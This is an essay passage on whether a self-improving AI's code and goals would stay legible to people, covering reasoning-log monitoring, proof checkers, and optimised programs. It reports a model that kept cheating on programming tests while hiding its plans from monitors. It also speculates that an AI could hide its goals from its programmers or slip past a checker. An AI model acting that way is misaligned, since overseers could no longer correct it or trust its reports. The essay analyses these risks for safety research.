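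Rewarding a record for looking good creates a different problem. Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, studied a model that had learned to pass programming tests by cheating and often wrote down its plans to do so. When they penalised it for writing such plans, it cheated less at first. Under stronger pressure, it kept cheating but stopped writing down its plans.

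This is a problem for the poor man's flight recorder, because the programmers are supposed to read the log and use it to correct the AI. An AI that learned from their corrections could learn which thoughts to keep out of the log. Yudkowsky could answer that his AI would understand what the corrections were for and want them to succeed, but that again assumes its goals are sound.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra acknowledges that the model's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Astra's design has also caused concern because it uses looped Transformers, networks that pass data through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing anything down. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further until nobody could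 read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Competition would similarly have given a seed AI team a strong reason to skip the work of keeping its system legible, though a team without rivals could have chosen to do it.

### A readable specification for unreadable code

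People could also let the code become unreadable and keep a readable specification beside it. A specification states what a program must do, but not how. If somebody can prove that the code always meets the specification, people can learn what the program does by reading the specification.

The absolute value of a number is its size without its sign, so the absolute value of −5 is 5. A readable program for it is:

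```
if x is negative, return -x
otherwise, return x
```

An optimiser might replace this with the following version, which contains no "if" and can run faster on some processors:

```
y = x >> 31
return (x ^ y) - y
```

Here `x` is a whole number stored in 32 binary digits, or bits, and `^` is the XOR operation from the Nim program. The instruction `x >> 31` moves every bit 31 places to the right and fills the gap with copies of the leftmost bit, which is 1 for negative numbers and 0 for all others. So `y` consists of 32 ones if `x` is negative, which is how computers store −1, and of 32 zeros if it isn't. With `x` = −5, the calculation goes like this:

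| Step | Last eight bits | Value |
|---|---|---|
| `x` | 11111011 | −5 |
| `y = x >> 31` | 11111111 | −1 |
| `x ^ y` | 00000100 | 4 |
| `(x ^ y) - y` | 00000101 | 5 |

Trusting the second program for every input requires a general argument. When `x` is zero or positive, `y` is 0, so neither the XOR nor the subtraction changes `x`. When `x` is negative, `y` is −1, which is stored as 32 ones, so the XOR flips every bit of `x`. In the standard way of storing negative numbers, this gives −`x` − 1. Subtracting −1 then adds 1 and leaves −`x`, as the readable version requires.

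A computer could also confirm this by trying all 4.3 billion possible inputs, but that soon becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. A program that takes two such numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs. A proof covers all of them at once, while testing a billion every second would take about 585 years.

Computer scientists have developed two ways to use such proofs. *Translation Validation* (Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, 1998) deals with compilers, which are large programs with bugs of their own. Proving that a compiler will never make a mistake is very hard, so the paper proposes checking its output each time it runs. A separate tool compares the program that went in with the program that came out and tries to prove that they match. If it can't, the engineers reject the output, although it may have been correct. A seed AI would take the place of the compiler, and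 people would keep control of the tool.

*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) sets out a way for a recipient to check that a program is safe without trusting its supplier or following its code. The recipient publishes a safety policy, for instance that the program must never touch memory outside a certain area. The supplier sends the code with a formal proof that it obeys the policy, and the recipient runs a small program that checks each step of the proof. This checking is mechanical, even though finding the proof may take great ingenuity. The method would suit a seed AI well, because an AI too clever for people to follow could find the proofs, and people would have to understand only the policy and the checker.

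A checker outside the AI's control would also answer the objection about intact goals better than the injunction does, because it would reject a bad rewrite whatever the AI wanted. To get a bad rewrite through, the AI would have to bypass the checker or find a mistake in it or in the specification.

The absolute value program shows how a mistake in the specification could survive. A signed 32-bit integer can range from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the lowest value has no positive counterpart. On a machine where numbers that are too large wrap round to the bottom of the range, both programs return −2,147,483,648 for that input. A proof that the programs match would be valid, even though both give a negative absolute value. Anyone who cared about that case would have to notice it in the readable version.

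The method is much harder to apply to a program meant to have general intelligence. Every number has one correct absolute value, and the two programs differ only in how they compute it. One could similarly specify sorting by requiring the output to contain the same items as the input, in sorted order. Nobody can write a comparable specification for understanding a question or making a good plan.

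The designers might try using the seed itself as the specification, since people can read it. But if every successor had to give the same answers as the seed, the AI could become faster but not wiser. That requirement suits an optimised absolute value program, but the purpose of making an AI more intelligent is to get different and better answers. A specification that allows this has to define which differences count as improvements. It would need to refer to things outside the computer, such as whether a plan will hurt anybody, so a proof about the code would be only as reliable as the AI's model of the world.

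Partial specifications would be easier. The designers could require a proof that every successor still writes to the log, or never sends data over the network. These properties are worth having, and people could understand them without understanding the rest of the program. But they wouldn't reveal what the AI was trying to achieve, and it might do a great deal of harm while satisfying all of them.

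The AI would also have to give up some good improvements, because no procedure can decide, for every possible pair of programs, whether they always give the same answers. It would have to reject any change that it couldn't prove acceptable, and the most radical redesigns would probably be the hardest to prove acceptable.

### Whether the AI would write its goals down

Omohundro thought part of a readable specification might appear without any effort from the designers, because he predicted that self-improving systems would clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. If he was right, the goals, which people most need to identify, would become easier to find as the AI developed, even while the rest of the program became harder to follow.

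In a 2008 conference talk, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) said that programmers may at first leave an AI's goals buried in a complicated algorithm. He argued that an AI that can reason about the effects of its actions will infer that later versions will modify themselves. To make those modifications serve its present goals, it should establish clearly what those goals are.

The thermostat whose two rules keep a room near 73 degrees shows how a program could change its goal by accident. Suppose a program containing these rules raises the cooling point from 74 to 76 to save electricity, but leaves the heating point at 72. The middle of the range, and so the goal, is now 74. A program that had first recorded the goal "keep the room near 73" could have checked the change against it and caught the error.

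Omohundro also drew on the economic theory of rational choice. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel. According to the theory, any agent that can't lose resources in such ways must behave as if it were maximising a utility function. But an agent could behave this way without storing a utility function anywhere, so the prediction that the goals will be explicit depends mainly on the argument about later modifications.

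Readers at LessWrong questioned that argument in *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?*, a discussion that quotes the relevant passage of the 2008 paper. The opening post asks why a program that merely happens to act as though it had goals would try to stabilise them. One reply grants that an agent has goals but doubts that it must spell them out to build a successor that shares them, since one can construct a number that has factors without listing them. These objections apply less to the seed AI that Yudkowsky planned, whose designers meant to give it a goal system from the start, than to AIs of "any design", as Omohundro put it.

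For transparency, it matters more whether people could understand the explicit goals. In the passage quoted at LessWrong, Omohundro wrote that the system has to make its objectives "clear to itself", but he did not claim that they would be clear to people. The system could state its goals in unlabeled concepts it had invented, using whatever notation took up the least space. In his talk, he also mentions an unusual case in which storing the utility function takes so many resources that the system deletes the parts it doesn't expect to use.

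Omohundro also expected the code around the goals to become obscure. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) predicted that self-improving systems would find optimisations too complicated for any human programmer to attempt, such as keeping data compressed in main memory and unpacking it only in the small, fast memory beside the processor. He acknowledged the worry that people who understand today's version might not understand the next one. He answered that economic theory would let them predict its behaviour, though this would not help them read the program itself.

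An AI might sometimes want others to know its goals. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the example of an agent that adds a taste for retribution to its utility function, then reveals the change so that enemies will believe its threats and behave as it wishes. Omohundro also expected a self-improving system to guard its utility function by copying it and locking the copies away. Its own programmers are the people most likely to change that function. The AI could let them read a copy at little risk if they would approve of its goals, but it would have good reason to hide every copy if its goals would alarm them.

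## The case that self-modification was not the decisive step

Rewriting may not be what puts a seed AI's transparency at risk, although both those who expect the AI to lose its transparency and those who expect it to protect that transparency assume so. Developers might have built a powerful AI that never rewrote itself. Self-modification might be only a special case of AI systems designing AI systems, which could make the results easier or harder to understand. And a program that learns might have become opaque before it changed any of its own code.

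### An AI that leaves its own code alone

*Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes the plainest alternative to a seed AI. It is an entry on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky and others explained ideas in AI safety. The builders would use algorithms that people already understood, and the finished AI would modify itself little or not at all. Its power might come from hardware. In the entry's example, a company runs algorithms similar to deep learning (the training of large neural networks) on a computing cluster like Google's or Amazon's, and the AI becomes able to solve protein folding and build nanotechnology. People continuously monitor its processes and the problems it is trying to solve.

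Several safety problems would become much simpler if the AI didn't rewrite itself. One is reflective stability, the problem of designing features that an AI would choose to keep after examining itself. Another is ontology identification, the problem of finding the parts of an AI's picture of the world that correspond to the things its goals are about, such as people. This is presumably easier if the AI doesn't keep redesigning that picture. The builders could also limit dangerous abilities more easily, since the AI wouldn't be adding to them by rewriting itself.

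In return, the builders would give up whatever the AI could have gained through self-improvement. Nobody knew how large that gain would be or how early it would come, so Arbital leaves open whether such an AI could reach an important level of ability first. If self-modification made a rival's program ten times as efficient, a cautious project with twenty times the hardware could still win, but no realistic budget would make up for a millionfold gain. This uncertainty was one reason MIRI didn't restrict its research to such designs.

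The argument that transparency would have been temporary assumes that a seed AI must change most of its own program to reach general intelligence. The Arbital proposal denies that general AI has to be built this way. This avoids the argument without refuting it, because the assumption could still be true of any seed AI that somebody did build.

Builders who try to make an AI that doesn't improve itself may fail. People can't modify their own brain functions, but they built calculators because they didn't always like the way they did arithmetic. An AI that plays Nim by a method people can read could similarly write a table of good moves to a separate file and take all its moves from there. Its original code would be intact, but an inspector who read only that code would learn very little about how the AI now plays. A more capable AI might write itself a whole new planner.

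The risk is greatest when an AI's way of thinking is very different from the way it would prefer to think. Constant supervision might catch most of its attempts to get around the design but could miss some. The builders might therefore need progress on corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it. They would still have reason to study reflective stability, so that they could choose a design the AI had little wish to change.

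An AI might also choose not to rewrite itself. Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI able to improve itself would have reason to fear more capable systems, including the ones its self-improvement would produce. He takes most of his arguments from the literature on why people should fear such systems. Yudkowsky and Omohundro expected a self-improving system to protect its goals, which could lead it to turn down an upgrade that might corrupt them. But the better an AI became at writing successors that share its goals, the less reason this motive would give it to refuse.

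### Improvement in a development process

The engineer Eric Drexler, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), argues that rapid improvement doesn't have to happen inside a running agent. For example, a development centre can collect data from a fleet of self-driving cars over millions of miles, use the data to produce a better driving program, test it and send it to every car. The driving improves, although no car edits its own software. Each released version is fixed, so engineers can examine it for as long as they like before anyone depends on it.

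Each advance in this process could still speed up the next. If AI can eventually automate any human task, it can automate the tasks that make up AI research, such as devising training algorithms, searching for better network designs and designing chips. Drexler told the 2018 EA Global conference, an effective altruism conference, that an "AI technology base" would improve recursively, rather than an agent striving to become more intelligent.

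He also thinks developers would have little reason to put the whole process inside one agent. Enclosing a complicated system in an agent doesn't simplify it, and requiring the system to act on its own makes it harder to build. Anyone with the technology for a self-transforming agent could more easily use it to automate ordinary development, and then produce whatever specialised programs people wanted.

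Drexler calls research and development a transparent process because it consists of separate tasks that people can inspect. But he accepts that neural networks may remain opaque, and looks to control them at their boundaries. A component that never receives a piece of information can't pass it on, however strange its internal code. Observers can also learn much from the services a system uses. A program that organises food production will use services for preparing and delivering food. If it starts using one that helps to synthesise neurotoxins, a monitor could flag this without understanding how either program works.

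Drexler rejects the first premise for much the same reason as Arbital. He also gives grounds for rejecting the fifth step, that constraints can't replace inspection. Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to remove constraints that its goals didn't support, but a fixed component with limited inputs has no opportunity to do that.

Less transparency would survive than this might suggest. Drexler expects basic research to need very little human intervention, because its products are building blocks that don't affect the world directly. People might then understand how the process was organised but find the algorithms passing through it as foreign as a seed AI's hundredth version. He also concedes that combinations of stable components could behave unexpectedly, and that the same services could help somebody build a dangerous self-modifying agent.

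### Self-modification as ordinary AI design

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments under the Arbital entry that it relied on a distinction he couldn't see. People already develop AI with powerful software tools, and he expected these tools to improve until human involvement no longer helped. AI systems would then be designing and implementing AI systems, and he saw no meaningful difference between this and self-modification. Better tools could increase or reduce people's understanding and control of the resulting systems, depending on the kind of tool. For instance, one tool might produce fast programs that nobody can follow, while another might look for the simplest program that does the job.

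This contradicts the fourth step of the original argument, that repeated rewriting will leave people unable to understand the program. If Christiano is right, the outcome depends on what the tools are good at, not on whether they are working on their own code or another program's.

Christiano then tried to reconstruct Yudkowsky's worry in his own terms. AI systems might become extremely good at making AI more capable but much less good at making it controllable. People would then need a method of control they could apply to each new system without help from its designers. Christiano pointed out that this difficulty comes from the tools' uneven abilities, not from their being AI systems. Developers could refuse the tools' help and proceed slowly, but their competitors would have to do the same. He thought this approach was doomed unless the world became convinced that the situation was extraordinarily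 dire.

Even in a slow and careful project, an AI might start designing other AIs on its own. Christiano thought this added little, because developers whose AI is doing things they don't want have already lost. The only exception he could find was an unauthorised AI inside the project that grew powerful very quickly, or hid while it grew. In that case, self-modification could turn a local failure into a catastrophe.

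Yudkowsky replied that these were the scenarios that worried him. He compared AI to a rocket, which he thought was harder to align than to fuel. He considered it extremely probable that AI algorithms that create other AI algorithms would help "not at all" with alignment or reflective stability, unless they already amounted to a full Friendly AI. His examples were Eurisko, which managed some self-improvement but left every problem of control to Lenat, and natural selection, which produced human intelligence in a similar way. These are weak support for such a strong claim. Eurisko was a single program, and natural selection has no foresight that could help anyone control what it produces.

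In his reply, he also said that a neural network in training can be described as improving itself, but he thought that training in the systems of the time didn't change the algorithm so much that people no longer understood what was going on. He was concerned about AI-made improvements that would leave important parts of the system very hard to understand, so that existing work on transparency no longer applied. A design that doesn't improve itself becomes important if a large organisation, perhaps with a lead in algorithms, can give up those improvements without falling behind a smaller one. The large organisation could then run known algorithms on a vast amount of hardware and monitor the AI's thoughts.

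Yudkowsky expected that designers of a seed AI would need a huge amount of work to make transparency reflectively stable, so that the AI would choose to keep it through every round of self-improvement. Designers who stay with known algorithms would avoid much of this work because they wouldn't need the AI to choose transparency, provided it isn't quietly building the equivalent of a calculator.

Christiano answered that he wasn't yet convinced, and listed reasons AI might help less with control than with capability. He thought the biggest was probably that developers can test capability empirically but may have to rely on people to check work on control. They can time a sorting routine, for example, but may need human judgement to decide whether a successor treats people well, and that judgement could be slow, expensive or inadequate. He agreed that this might give people a comparative advantage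 in work on control, but it didn't follow that AI would be no help.

He also considered the possibility that control research is simply harder than capability research. In that case, he argued, AI assistance would speed up both, and people and AI together would have about the same chance as people alone. That holds only if the assistance speeds up both about equally. If it made capability research ten times faster and control research twice as fast, people would fall further behind. Christiano had described this kind of uneven help at the start.

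Christiano's last concession was that having to update control methods through many redesigns makes the problem materially harder, especially if those methods depend on details of a particular system, and that keeping one design for longer can help. But he thought keeping a design longer brought a moderate gain in safety and sacrificed some performance, whereas Yudkowsky seemed to be claiming a difference in kind. Christiano maintained that if people can control one year's AI systems, letting those systems help design the next year's adds no significant difficulty. The exchange ends without settling how much AI would help people understand and control what it built.

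### Ten large changes or a billion small ones

In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an essay on Arbital, Christiano imagines an AI called A that shares our values and makes estimates as well as we do. A is considering whether to create another AI, B. To decide, A has to estimate the expected value of U, the score that these values give to an outcome, in a world where B exists. This is an estimate like any other, so A won't predictably overrate or underrate B, and the method is the same whether B is a completely new design or a modified version of A.

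The argument assumes that A has the right values, which is what a seed AI's designers would most want to establish. It also seems to ignore how small risks accumulate over many changes. Christiano answers that talk of billions of changes is misleading. Ten improvements of 30 per cent each multiply a system's efficiency by 1.3¹⁰, or nearly 14, and by then the AI is so much better at designing AI that the earlier safety work is obsolete. He thinks the number of changes to worry about is at most in the tens. With ten changes, a risk of one in 1,000 at each adds up to about 1 per cent.

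Developers can reduce the number of releases by saving up small improvements and releasing them together. If they wait until a package would raise productivity by 30 per cent, the system they use in the meantime is still at least 1/1.3, or about 77 per cent, as productive as it could have been, so the delay reduces their speed by less than a quarter.

If each edit carries its own independent risk, releasing the edits as a package is as dangerous as releasing them one at a time. Christiano replies that related changes tend to fail together, so their risks aren't independent. Packaging also gives developers something they have the resources to test thoroughly ten times.

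He worries less about ordinary bugs than about those that lead an AI to conceal them. He thinks it should be fairly easy to avoid a bug that subtly changes a program's aim while leaving nearly all of its behaviour intact. Each version could also watch its successor at work, and a monitor could presumably detect even the successor's calculation about when to deceive.

This last suggestion matters for transparency because an AI may be able to understand a successor that is 30 per cent better than itself, even when no human can follow either. People would still have to trust what each version reported about the next, and an early version with the wrong goals could approve a successor with the same goals.

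### Learning before rewriting

Another comment under the Arbital entry describes an agent that is good at finding new features, the patterns in data it uses to interpret the world. People give it an initial set, and over time it replaces them all with better ones. The commenter asks where this belongs in the classification, since it isn't self-modification in the classic sense. Yudkowsky had hoped that the representations of an AI built from known algorithms would be "reasonably transparent". An agent like this puts that hope in doubt, because its builders understand how it learns but didn't choose the features it ends up with.

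In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, a 2022 post, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth explains why people overestimate the transparency of hand-designed systems. His example is a causal model of the kind associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect:

```
season -> sprinkler -> wet pavement -> slippery pavement
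season -> rain      -> wet pavement
```

The model looks very easy to understand. But the mathematics doesn't use the words, and a computer would reason in exactly the same way with arbitrary names:

```
k4 -> t9 -> b2 -> m7
k4 -> w1 -> b2
```

With other labels, this diagram could be a model of sleep. The season affects bedroom temperature and how much someone exercises, both of these affect how well they sleep, and sleep affects how much they get done the next day. Nothing in the diagram except the labels shows what it is about, so the reader's sense of understanding came from labels that a person supplied. McDermott's complaint about the "hamburger" token therefore applies to the whole model.

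Wentworth argues that interpretability consists of working out what a system's internal parts refer to. When researchers find a unit in a neural network that responds reliably to trees, they have learned what that unit means. A node labelled "tree" in a causal model might not track trees, so to learn the equivalent they would have to remove the labels and work out the meanings again. He thinks they are no better at this than they are with neural networks. He suggests that we are lucky neural networks are winning, because nobody who looks at unlabelled units thinks they understand them.

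A commenter adds that any network big enough to be interesting is too big for programmers to label, so if an algorithm produced an accurate model with a billion intermediate nodes, that model would obviously be a black box as well. Naming a billion nodes at one a minute would take a person more than 8,000 years of full-time work, and some of the names would be wrong.

If a seed AI's concepts came from learning, its designers might never have been able to tell from the program how it works or what it aims at, even if its source code was still exactly as they wrote it. The fourth step of the original argument assumes that they once could, since it holds that people could "no longer" do so after enough rewrites.

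Several commenters think Wentworth goes too far. One compares how many unlabelled parameters (adjustable quantities) a probabilistic model and a neural network need for the same problem. If the probabilistic model needs five and the neural network needs 5,000, the probabilistic model is plainly easier to understand. If they need a trillion and a quadrillion, the probabilistic model is still simpler in a literal sense, but nobody can understand either. On this view the difference is one of degree, and it may stop mattering at the scale of general intelligence.

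Another commenter argues that designed structure helps even when the contents are obscure. Suppose researchers discovered that a neural network was carrying out a known method of probabilistic inference on some enormous, unlabelled Bayesian network. That would be a great advance, because they would know what kind of computation the network was doing and which parts they still had to examine. People who build the system around a Bayesian network have this knowledge from the start. A respondent partly accepts the argument, but points out that a Bayesian network without the inference method around it is a circuit much like a neural network.

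A commenter who works on probabilistic programming, which expresses models as computer programs, gives two examples of large systems that people understand. The Unity game engine models the physical world, and Pixar's RenderMan models how light forms an image. Both may be too complex for any one person to grasp, yet he considers them far more interpretable than learned neural models. But people wrote both programs, and he admits that methods for getting a machine to write programs like these are in their infancy.

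His main critic accepts that a machine can learn a small readable model, such as one for recognising handwritten characters. The critic doubts that the model will stay readable when it has to cover everything from the colour of tyres to the mathematical tricks of a great physicist, which might make it a billion times more complicated. Many of those tricks have no English name.

A seed AI would have had plenty of designed structure. Its programmers might have known which part held its concepts and which part evaluated its plans, which would have narrowed the search for its goals. But they would still have needed to know what the concepts referred to. The seed would have been easiest to read before it had learned anything. By the time it had its own ideas of harm and benefit, those ideas might already have been among the unlabelled nodes.

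## Does optimisation make programs unreadable?

According to the original argument, a seed AI's transparency was bound to be temporary, which implies that a program that rewrites itself for performance must eventually become unreadable. Nobody can check this on a seed AI, but since the 1980s researchers have used machines to search for better programs and circuits, and have then tried to understand the results. In some cases a short explanation was enough, but in at least one the experts never fully understood the result.

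### Four instructions instead of nine

Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987) describes a program that looks for the shortest list of processor instructions that will do a given job. The user supplies a working program. The superoptimizer then generates every program one instruction long, every program two instructions long, and so on, until it finds one that behaves the same way. It tests each one on a few well-chosen inputs, which lets it try 50,000 programs a second. But the number of candidates grows exponentially with length, so the method stopped being practical at about 13 instructions.

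One job was to report a number's sign, giving 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. A compiler used nine instructions. Massalin thought most programmers would need eight and clever ones six. He expected them to compare the number with zero and jump to different parts of the program. The superoptimizer found a four-instruction version with no comparisons or jumps. In the table, `d0` and `d1` are storage slots in the processor, and `d0` initially holds the number. The carry is a single bit that passes an overflow from one instruction to the next.

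| Instruction | Effect | Negative number | Zero | Positive number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `add d0, d0` | doubles `d0` and moves its sign bit into the carry | carry = 1 | carry = 0 | carry = 0 |
| `subx d1, d1` | subtracts `d1` and the carry from `d1` | `d1` = −1 | `d1` = 0 | `d1` = 0 |
| `negx d0` | sets the carry unless the number was zero | carry = 1 | carry = 0 | carry = 1 |
| `addx d1, d1` | doubles `d1` and adds the carry | `d1` = −1 | `d1` = 0 | `d1` = 1 |

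Massalin called the logic "really convoluted", and few people would guess what these instructions do by reading them, but a small table is enough to explain them completely. Massalin checked the superoptimizer's programs by hand and had not found a wrong one.

People could also learn from the results, and a trick that looks alien at first can become familiar to programmers. The first two instructions turn a number's sign into 0 or −1, and they appear again in the superoptimizer's program for absolute value, which works the same way as the version with `x >> 31`. Massalin hoped to compile a list of such sequences for reuse.

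The superoptimizer is therefore evidence that optimised code will look strange, but much weaker evidence that nobody will understand it. Massalin found it most useful for improving small sections of a program while leaving the overall logic as a person had written it, so people could still maintain the whole program.

### A circuit that nobody designed

Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, applied artificial evolution to a field-programmable gate array, a chip with a grid of small cells whose functions and connections depend on bits in the chip's memory. Thompson used a ten-by-ten corner of the grid, where 1,800 bits described an entire circuit. The task was to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, ideally by holding the output at five volts for one and zero for the other. The circuit had no clock to time the tones, and each cell responded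 within a few nanoseconds, at least 20,000 times shorter than the period of either tone.

The search began with 50 random bit strings. A computer loaded each string into the real chip, played the chip five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored how much the average output voltage differed between the tones. It copied the best circuit unchanged into the next generation and filled the other 49 places by recombining and mutating good circuits, with about three random changes to each. After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the best circuit's behaviour looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

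To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held their outputs constant, fixing more of them as long as performance didn't drop. This left 32 cells that he couldn't fix without making the circuit work less well. Several of them had no connected path to the output. One cell's output wasn't connected to anything, yet fixing it badly damaged performance. Thompson suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. The circuit also made mistakes outside the temperature range of about ten degrees in which it had evolved, and its score fell by roughly 7 per cent when Thompson loaded it into a different part of the same chip.

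Later tests explained some of this. The cells with no path to the output lie beside or on important signal paths, and they alter delays on which the circuit depends. But the core of the timing mechanism remained unexplained. The circuit goes quiet during each pulse of the tone, then responds correctly to the pulse's length within 200 nanoseconds of its end. Neither a simulation nor a copy made from separate chips could do this, and the engineers could only guess that a stray electrical charge was keeping the time. Even without understanding how the circuit worked, they could answer an important safety question, which was whether it might work for months and then fail. They found this very unlikely because every pulse resets the whole circuit to a fixed state.

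Other evolved circuits have been hard to explain. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) quotes the researchers Bird and Layzell, who had evolved oscillators and had difficulty explaining how the circuits worked.

Thompson's circuit is good evidence that optimisation can produce something its makers can't understand, but it is weaker evidence about software. Engineers normally use these chips under rules that make each cell behave as a simple logic gate. Thompson deliberately left out those rules, so the search could exploit any physical property of the silicon. The parts of a program on an ordinary computer affect each other mainly through instructions and memory, which people can trace. A seed AI that rewrote only its software would therefore have had little chance to exploit physical effects such as stray charges, although one that designed its own chips might have done so.

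### AlphaDev's sorting routines

In 2023 the AI company DeepMind applied a much more powerful search to Massalin's problem. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) presented AlphaDev, which writes short routines for sorting a few numbers. Large sorting programs call such routines repeatedly. In *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm* (2023), the C library author Justine described the work as deep learning applied to superoptimisation.

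The team treated programming as a game for one player. Each move adds one processor instruction, and the score depends on whether the routine sorts test sequences correctly and on how short or fast it is. A neural network learned which moves were worth trying by playing the game, without human programs to imitate. To sort three numbers, AlphaDev needed 17 instructions, where the best human routine in the comparison had 18. For four numbers it matched the human routine's 28, and for five it needed 42 instead of 46. In a routine that could handle any list of up to four numbers, it cut the number of instructions from 66 to 37.

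Its most famous discovery concerns three numbers, A, B and C. The standard method is a sorting network, a fixed series of comparisons, each of which puts the smaller of two numbers first. It begins by comparing the second number with the third and swapping them if necessary, so that B is no larger than C. The rest of the routine then fills the three positions as follows:

| Position | Standard routine | AlphaDev's routine |
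|---|---|---|
| First | smallest of A, B and C | smaller of A and B |
| Second | larger of B and min(A, C) | the same |
| Third | larger of A and C | the same |

Suppose the numbers are 7, 9 and 4. The first comparison reorders them as 7, 4, 9. The routine then takes the smaller of 7 and 4 as the smallest number, and correctly returns 4, 7 and 9. If someone ran only the later part of AlphaDev's routine on 7, 9 and 4, it would return 7, 9 and 7, losing the 4. This can't happen in the full routine, because the first comparison ensures that the third number, C, is never smaller than the second, B. The routine therefore doesn't need an instruction to check C again when it finds the smallest number.

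Mankowitz and Michi (2023), in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, wrote that the move "looks like a mistake but is actually a shortcut". An inspector who read only the later part of the program could reasonably call it a mistake, because the code that makes it correct is in a different part. Optimisation often has this effect. It removes work that one part of a program does only because its author didn't rely on another part, and afterwards nobody can judge the parts separately. This hardly matters here because the whole routine is so short.

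The DeepMind team worked out what AlphaDev's routines did and translated them into the programming language C++. The maintainers of a standard C++ library accepted the translations, making the first change to that part of the library in over a decade. The new code sorted lists of five numbers up to 70 per cent faster, and lists of more than 250,000 about 1.7 per cent faster. For lists of five, the team used a 43-instruction routine instead of the shortest one because it translated into more efficient C++.

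Other researchers soon made the discoveries less mysterious. In *Minimizing Sorting Networks at the Sub-Comparator Level*, Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp showed that the improved networks, which had up to eight inputs, were all special cases of something more general. In *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, Ullrich and Hack developed a systematic search that ran on an ordinary laptop about a hundred times faster than AlphaDev, and could list every correct routine of this kind for three numbers.

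The strangeness may also have been unnecessary. AlphaDev's developers said they had proved by brute force that no routine for sorting three numbers could have fewer than 17 instructions. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) presents one with 14, which uses a loop, and one with 15, which looks up each number's position in a table. AlphaDev had worked with a limited set of instructions, so the original claim may still hold within that set. But Neri also wrote a straightforward C++ version, in which each line corresponds to one instruction. It compiled to 18 instructions, and AlphaDev's routine took between 6 and 29 per cent longer in Neri's benchmarks. The benchmarks covered only a few processors and compilers, but they show that the shortest code isn't always the fastest, and that an AI optimising for speed might sometimes have produced code a person could read.

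### Searching in source code

DeepMind's FunSearch (2023), described by Romera-Paredes and colleagues in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, searched for better programs in Python, a language meant for people to read. FunSearch gives a few of the best programs so far to a language model trained on a great deal of human code, and the model writes a new one. Another program runs and scores it, and the best attempts go back to the model as examples.

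Researchers tried FunSearch on a problem that resembles the card game Set. Each card has eight features, such as colour and shape, and each feature has three possible values. Three cards form a set if every feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. The goal is to lay out as many cards as possible without any three forming a set. The largest known layout had 496 cards, and FunSearch found one with 512. Its output was a short function that gives each card a priority. A fixed program then goes through the cards in that order and adds each one that doesn't complete a set.

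Romera-Paredes and colleagues counted readability among the method's advantages. While reading a program for a related problem, they noticed a symmetry in the solution it built. They restricted the next search to solutions with that symmetry and got a better result on a larger version of the problem.

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in 2025, can work on longer programs and in many languages. The user describes the problem and supplies a simple first program and an evaluator that scores each attempt. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) likens the process to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations and the evaluator measuring fitness. AlphaEvolve resembles Thompson's experiment in this respect, but its mutations come from a model trained extensively on code written by people.

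Google used AlphaEvolve to find a rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres. Novikov and colleagues, who presented the system, reported that the rule recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. They preferred it to a neural network partly because engineers could more easily interpret the code, debug it and predict what it would do.

A readable program can still produce an answer that nobody understands. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best, by improving a program that searches for such methods. Anyone can read the search program and confirm the answer by doing the algebra. But the answer is a large table of coefficients that doesn't explain why 48 multiplications are enough.

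Outside groups have since built similar systems, including the open-source *CodeEvolve* (2025), which matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. Its developers call the framework transparent, meaning that other people can inspect and rerun it, not that the evolved programs are easy to follow. The claims about readable programs come mainly from the people who built FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. They didn't ask programmers new to the code to explain or repair it, which would have been a more convincing test.

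Telling the machine what to look for is also hard, even when its code is readable. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who worked with AlphaEvolve for many months and had to keep revising their instructions as they discovered constraints they had not thought to mention. But a person supplied the goal in each of these projects, so even the engineers who couldn't explain how Thompson's circuit kept time knew what it was for. A seed AI's inspectors would have had to find its goals inside the program, and none of these programs contains a goal system that anyone could have practised on.

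### When optimised code stays readable

The cases differ in several ways at once:

| Case | How the search worked | What it changed | Size of the result | Could experts explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superoptimizer | tried every program in order of length | processor instructions | up to about 13 instructions | yes |
| Thompson's circuit | random mutation and selection | functions and wiring of a chip | 32 essential cells | only partly |
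| AlphaDev | neural network that learned without human examples | processor instructions | 17 instructions for three numbers | yes |
| FunSearch and AlphaEvolve | language model that had learned from human code | mostly source code | from a short function to a longer program | yes, according to their developers |

There are too few cases to say exactly how much each difference matters. But neither the superoptimizer nor AlphaDev learned from human code, and experts could explain what both of them found. So a search can produce code that people understand without learning from human code, at least if the result is small.

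A model trained on human code tends to use familiar methods and sensible names, which makes its programs easier to read. It may lose this tendency under heavy optimisation, since language models trained on human text became harder to check when researchers rewarded them only for correct answers.

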